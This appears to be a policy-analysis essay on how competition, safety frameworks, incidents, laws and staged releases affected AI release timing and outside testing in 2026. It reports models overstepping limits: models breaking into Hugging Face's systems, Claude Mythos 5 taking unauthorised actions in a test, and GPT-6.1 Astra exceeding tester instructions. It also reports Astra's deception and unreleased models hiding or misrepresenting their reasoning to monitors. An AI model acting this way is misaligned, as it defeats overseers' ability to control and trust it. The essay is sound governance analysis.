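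METR's testing windows for OpenAI's models were already short before DeepSeek released R1. METR had six days with o1-preview four months before R1 came out, seven days with GPT-4.5 a month after it, and three weeks with o3 by April. If R1 had made OpenAI cut METR's time, the window for GPT-4.5 should have been noticeably shorter than the one for o1-preview. This is only a rough check, because one pair of models can't rule out a small effect, and OpenAI may have trimmed its internal tests instead.

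Google's Gemini 3 provides even less evidence. After it came out, the UK institute's review window for Anthropic's main model shrank from eight days to three working days, but CAISI's stayed at a week. Anthropic was also less exposed to competition from Gemini 3 than OpenAI was.

The timing of some tests suggests that the launch date was not the only limit on testing. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI released the model. The tests may have been complete by then, or OpenAI may have needed the results early enough to act on them.

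Several testers offer explanations that have little to do with rivals. Chan attributes short windows, restricted access and expensive tests to a system in which companies choose whether to let evaluators in at all. Charnock and colleagues add that longer evaluations take up developers' staff time and may interfere with release schedules. A company with no competitors would still have some of these reasons to keep outside testing short.

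Competition can also limit outside evaluators' access to models. Evaluators often work for several AI companies, and Charnock and colleagues note that they could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. A developer with a valuable lead might therefore give them less information or a more restricted version of the model, even if it were not rushing to release. In that case, a hit product could weaken review at the company that made it as well as at its rivals.

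OpenAI gives a technical explanation for its faster releases. In its April 2025 framework, it says that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models with less training than before, and that more frequent releases then called for more automated testing. This explanation links faster release to a different kind of review but doesn't mention pressure from a rival's product. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer a technical explanation to a competitive one. However, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for joint action by developers and for governments to "shift incentives" so that safety keeps up with capabilities. This suggests that it considers the present incentives inadequate.

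GPT-5.2 would be the best test, because OpenAI released it during its "code red" over Gemini 3, possibly up to 20 days early. Apollo assessed the model and found its capacity for deception broadly comparable to that of other recent models, so the hurry did not eliminate outside review. But miclchen's collection has no testing window for GPT-5.2. Outsiders could see whether testers lost any of those 20 days if OpenAI published the dates when Apollo and other testers received the model, and the dates it had originally planned.

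## What makes a developer hold a release back

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI cancelled a flagship model shortly before its planned launch. The main reasons were the companies' own safety rules and a series of security incidents. Laws now require developers to document how they test their models, but rarely require them to delay a release.

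### Rules a company sets for itself

A safety framework discourages hasty releases by setting some of the conditions for launch in advance. A manager who wants to launch can always guess that another week of testing would prevent little harm. The framework still requires a model with a given dangerous capability to have specific safeguards first, even if a rival has just released a product.

OpenAI applied such a rule to Astra in August. After a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber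 risk.

OpenAI was also responding to the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work.

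| What the developer held back | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its newest models | Hugging Face incident | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's large training run for later versions of Astra | Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | Until 28 August; start date not public |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | 27 days from warning to launch |
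| Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Cancelled; successor came 50 days later |

OpenAI did not answer questions about when its two-week pause began, according to Shepparton News, so outsiders can't work out how much time Astra lost.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, and Meta and Google had launches the same week. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's main index, which Willison quotes, level with OpenAI's previous flagship and five points below Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

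However, customers who followed only OpenAI's launches would barely have noticed the delay. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, while the company's main releases earlier in the year were 51 days apart on average. Astra might have been ready unusually early, in which case the delay held it back by more than those five days.

OpenAI reported better safety results for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It built tests in which a model could attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of them, and Astra in none. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of disguised requests for hacking help, up from 59 per cent. Some of that improvement would probably have come without a delay, because the company had been working on alignment (making models behave as intended) for much longer.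 Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Cancelling a flagship

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what testers had asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI did not cite a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

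OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out on schedule, customers would have had a new flagship 17 to 47 days sooner. In the meantime, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. OpenAI still had a new model to sell, the mid-range GPT-6.1 Terra, which it launched on 26 October.

This model was also easier for the company to skip than most. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, and that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before. The profit a company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is than the one already on sale, so a company that improves its models in small, frequent steps loses less by skipping one. The same decision would be much harder for a developer whose next model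 took a year's work and whose current one is losing customers.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". That may well be right, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

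*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. The company that runs the tests and sets the pass mark also loses the revenue if a model fails. OpenAI passed up some revenue in September, but that doesn't guarantee it will do so again when more is at stake.

### Incidents and staff

Anthropic's pause shows that an incident can lead a company to stop training temporarily even when its own rules don't require it. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 2 September, it had disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a company can pause when its rules allow it to continue. One of the two incidents behind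 the pause involved Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

After an incident, a developer can more easily imagine future harm and would bear more of the consequences. Before July, a manager could treat a model's escape from a test as a remote possibility. After that, another escape would anger customers, journalists and members of Congress. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have asked about another escape.

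Fear of losing staff can also lead a developer to hold a release back. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, and a company that alarms them may lose them to a rival. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Its heads of ethics and of safety systems had already left. Competition for staff can therefore favour caution, at least among researchers who worry about safety, even though competition for customers favours speed.

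Developers also have to divide their staff between security and products. Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security since April. That costs more than writing a policy document, because those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell.

### Buyers who bear the cost of accidents

A business that builds on another company's AI model has its own reason to want that model to be safe. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customer blames the agency. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example in a mathematical model of one AI supplier and several competing firms that use its AI.

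The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every firm. Each firm then bargains with the supplier over a fee, pays for extra safety training of its own, and decides how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much accidents add, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduce them. If *β* is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the cost of accidents.

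Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This example shows why, using invented numbers and Tsoy's profit formula without the supplier's fee. Two firms sell similar products and earn $45.9 million each. Either can spend $6 million on safety training that cuts its cost per unit from 40 cents to 37.

| Who invests | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
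|---|---|---|
| Neither | $45.9 million | $45.9 million |
| Only A | $47.9 million | $42.9 million |
| Both | $44.6 million | $44.6 million |

Firm A gains $2 million if it alone invests in safety, partly by taking sales from firm B. Firm B is then better off investing too, and both end up $1.3 million poorer than when they started, though their customers get safer products. In a race to release, firms acting in their own interest also leave each other worse off, but here competition pushes them towards more safety.

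The supplier may spend too little on safety. In the main version of Tsoy's model, it bears none of the cost of accidents and profits from safety only through higher fees. If better training is worth $10 million to its customers and the supplier can bargain for half of that, it will spend at most $5 million on the training. In the model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a very strict one can slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

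These results are only partly relevant to frontier developers. Tsoy deals with everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes, in which most victims would have no connection to the supplier or its customers. The main model has only one supplier, so it can't show whether rival developers would skimp on safety to keep up with one another.

There is little direct evidence that business buyers reward safety. Anthropic has traditionally been more publicly cautious than OpenAI, and it overtook OpenAI in business revenue in 2026, but the popularity of its coding tool is enough to explain that. Safeguards can also make a product worse to use. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. A programmer whose overnight task is stopped may try Claude instead, though a bank may welcome the protection.

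### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law sets no minimum testing period, and no official has to approve a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic's average revenue every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

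The European Union asks for more through its code of practice, which is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A developer that signs the code has to assess a model's severe risks, usually with outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for 20 business days for most evaluations, which could lengthen a review, since few published testing windows have been nearly that long.

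Since August 2026 the EU has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover. The maximum for Anthropic in 2026 would be about $140 million, less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Losing access to European customers would hurt far more, so the power to restrict market access is more likely to make a developer delay a release.

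Companies have mostly treated these laws as requirements their existing practices can meet. OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as an explanation of how its existing practices align with the new requirements. OpenAI notes that the legal duties, unlike its own framework, depend on how much computing power went into a model. A developer that learned to build a dangerous model with less computing power could therefore fall outside the law but still be bound by its own rules.

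In the United States, government testing before release is voluntary. In May, CAISI, the federal testing centre, announced agreements that allow it to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House briefed companies on a fuller process, but they still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see the models. Enterprise DNA, a website for business owners, relays a Bloomberg report that developers agreed to submit advanced models up to 30 days before release.

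Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the EU's figure. If government testers work alongside other outside testers, a developer that already allows four weeks for outside testing would face almost no extra delay, and one that allows a week would face about three more weeks. Because the commitment is for "up to" 30 days, a company could also submit a model much closer to release and still meet it. Astra launched 27 days after the warning, so even a full 30-day review need not have delayed it much further.

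The US government has restricted one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, more directly. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, the day Astra launched, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But the ban covers the Pentagon's own use, so Anthropic loses a customer but doesn't have to test for longer or release later.

OpenAI now asks for stricter laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), calls on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few companies with the most capable models. A company that expects to be careful anyway gains from such a rule because its rivals must face the same delay. Lehane also endorsed four California bills on safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined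 to support some of them. Regulating these subjects would not directly limit how soon OpenAI can release a model.

### Agreements between rivals

A developer that delays a release loses few customers if its competitors delay too. In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

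Competition law generally forbids rival companies to agree to hold products back, which is presumably why Anthropic asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable. Verification matters because each company gains most if the others slow down and it doesn't. It is also difficult, because training happens inside data centres that competitors can't enter.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has six signers and provides for four layers of controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, a promise of this kind does not slow anyone down. Audits could still help in a way the model leaves out, by correcting a developer's mistaken belief that a fast-moving rival has skimped on testing, but only if the auditor publishes enough for competitors to see how much testing was done.

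Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company's 2025 framework, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Unannounced pauses do little to reassure competitors. Anthropic disclosed its pause only after imposing it, so OpenAI could hardly have relied on it when deciding how long to hold Astra.

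### Launching to a few customers first

A staged release is a middle option between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it secret. The developer announces the model, gives a small group access, and widens that group as it gains confidence. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September to customers in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defence, with paying ChatGPT users and business customers to follow. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking capabilities. Anthropic had similarly given Mythos to selected partners in April before releasing a safer version in June.

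Early users in a staged release can find faults that the developer's own tests missed, and people who defend computer systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Other customers learn from the announcement that a better model is coming, so fewer of them leave. In the earlier example with strong lock-in, each week of delay cost the developer $38 million, $36 million of it from customers who went to a rival, and the developer stopped testing after one week. If a staged release persuades three quarters of those customers to wait, the weekly cost falls to $11 million. The developer would then test for a second week, which is worth $20 million to it, but not for a third, which is worth $10 million.

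A staged release can also speed up the race. Rivals see a launch and impressive test scores, and they may respond as if every customer already had the model. OpenAI said on the first day that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Most outsiders could not check this claim, and Willison wrote that evening that he would say more once he got access. A developer might announce a model before it is ready to keep customers from signing with a rival.

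A staged release can also make a safety review look more complete than it is. Most published records give the launch date as the end of testing, but part of the review now happens afterwards, with customers as the testers. That is reasonable if the group is small and the developer can withdraw the model. It is less reasonable if the company has already promised everyone else a release date, because fixing a fault found in the second week may mean missing that date. Outsiders could judge these reviews better if developers published how long each stage lasted and what would have made them stop.

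### Doubts about the strongest models

A sceptic could explain most of the 2026 delays without crediting the developers with much foresight. The training pauses came after models had done something alarming, and OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI attributed it to ordinary test results and announced no accident involving the model.

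By November, the concern inside the companies had shifted from when to release models to whether some should be released at all. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees of the two developers no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

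Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But these sources know the unreleased models, and almost nobody outside the companies does. Some of them feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

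Staff have also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use only. That would remove the pressure to finish a review before a rival's launch, but it might not end the race. A developer can pull ahead without selling anything by using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outside testing has mostly come just before a public launch, and a model that never launches could miss it.
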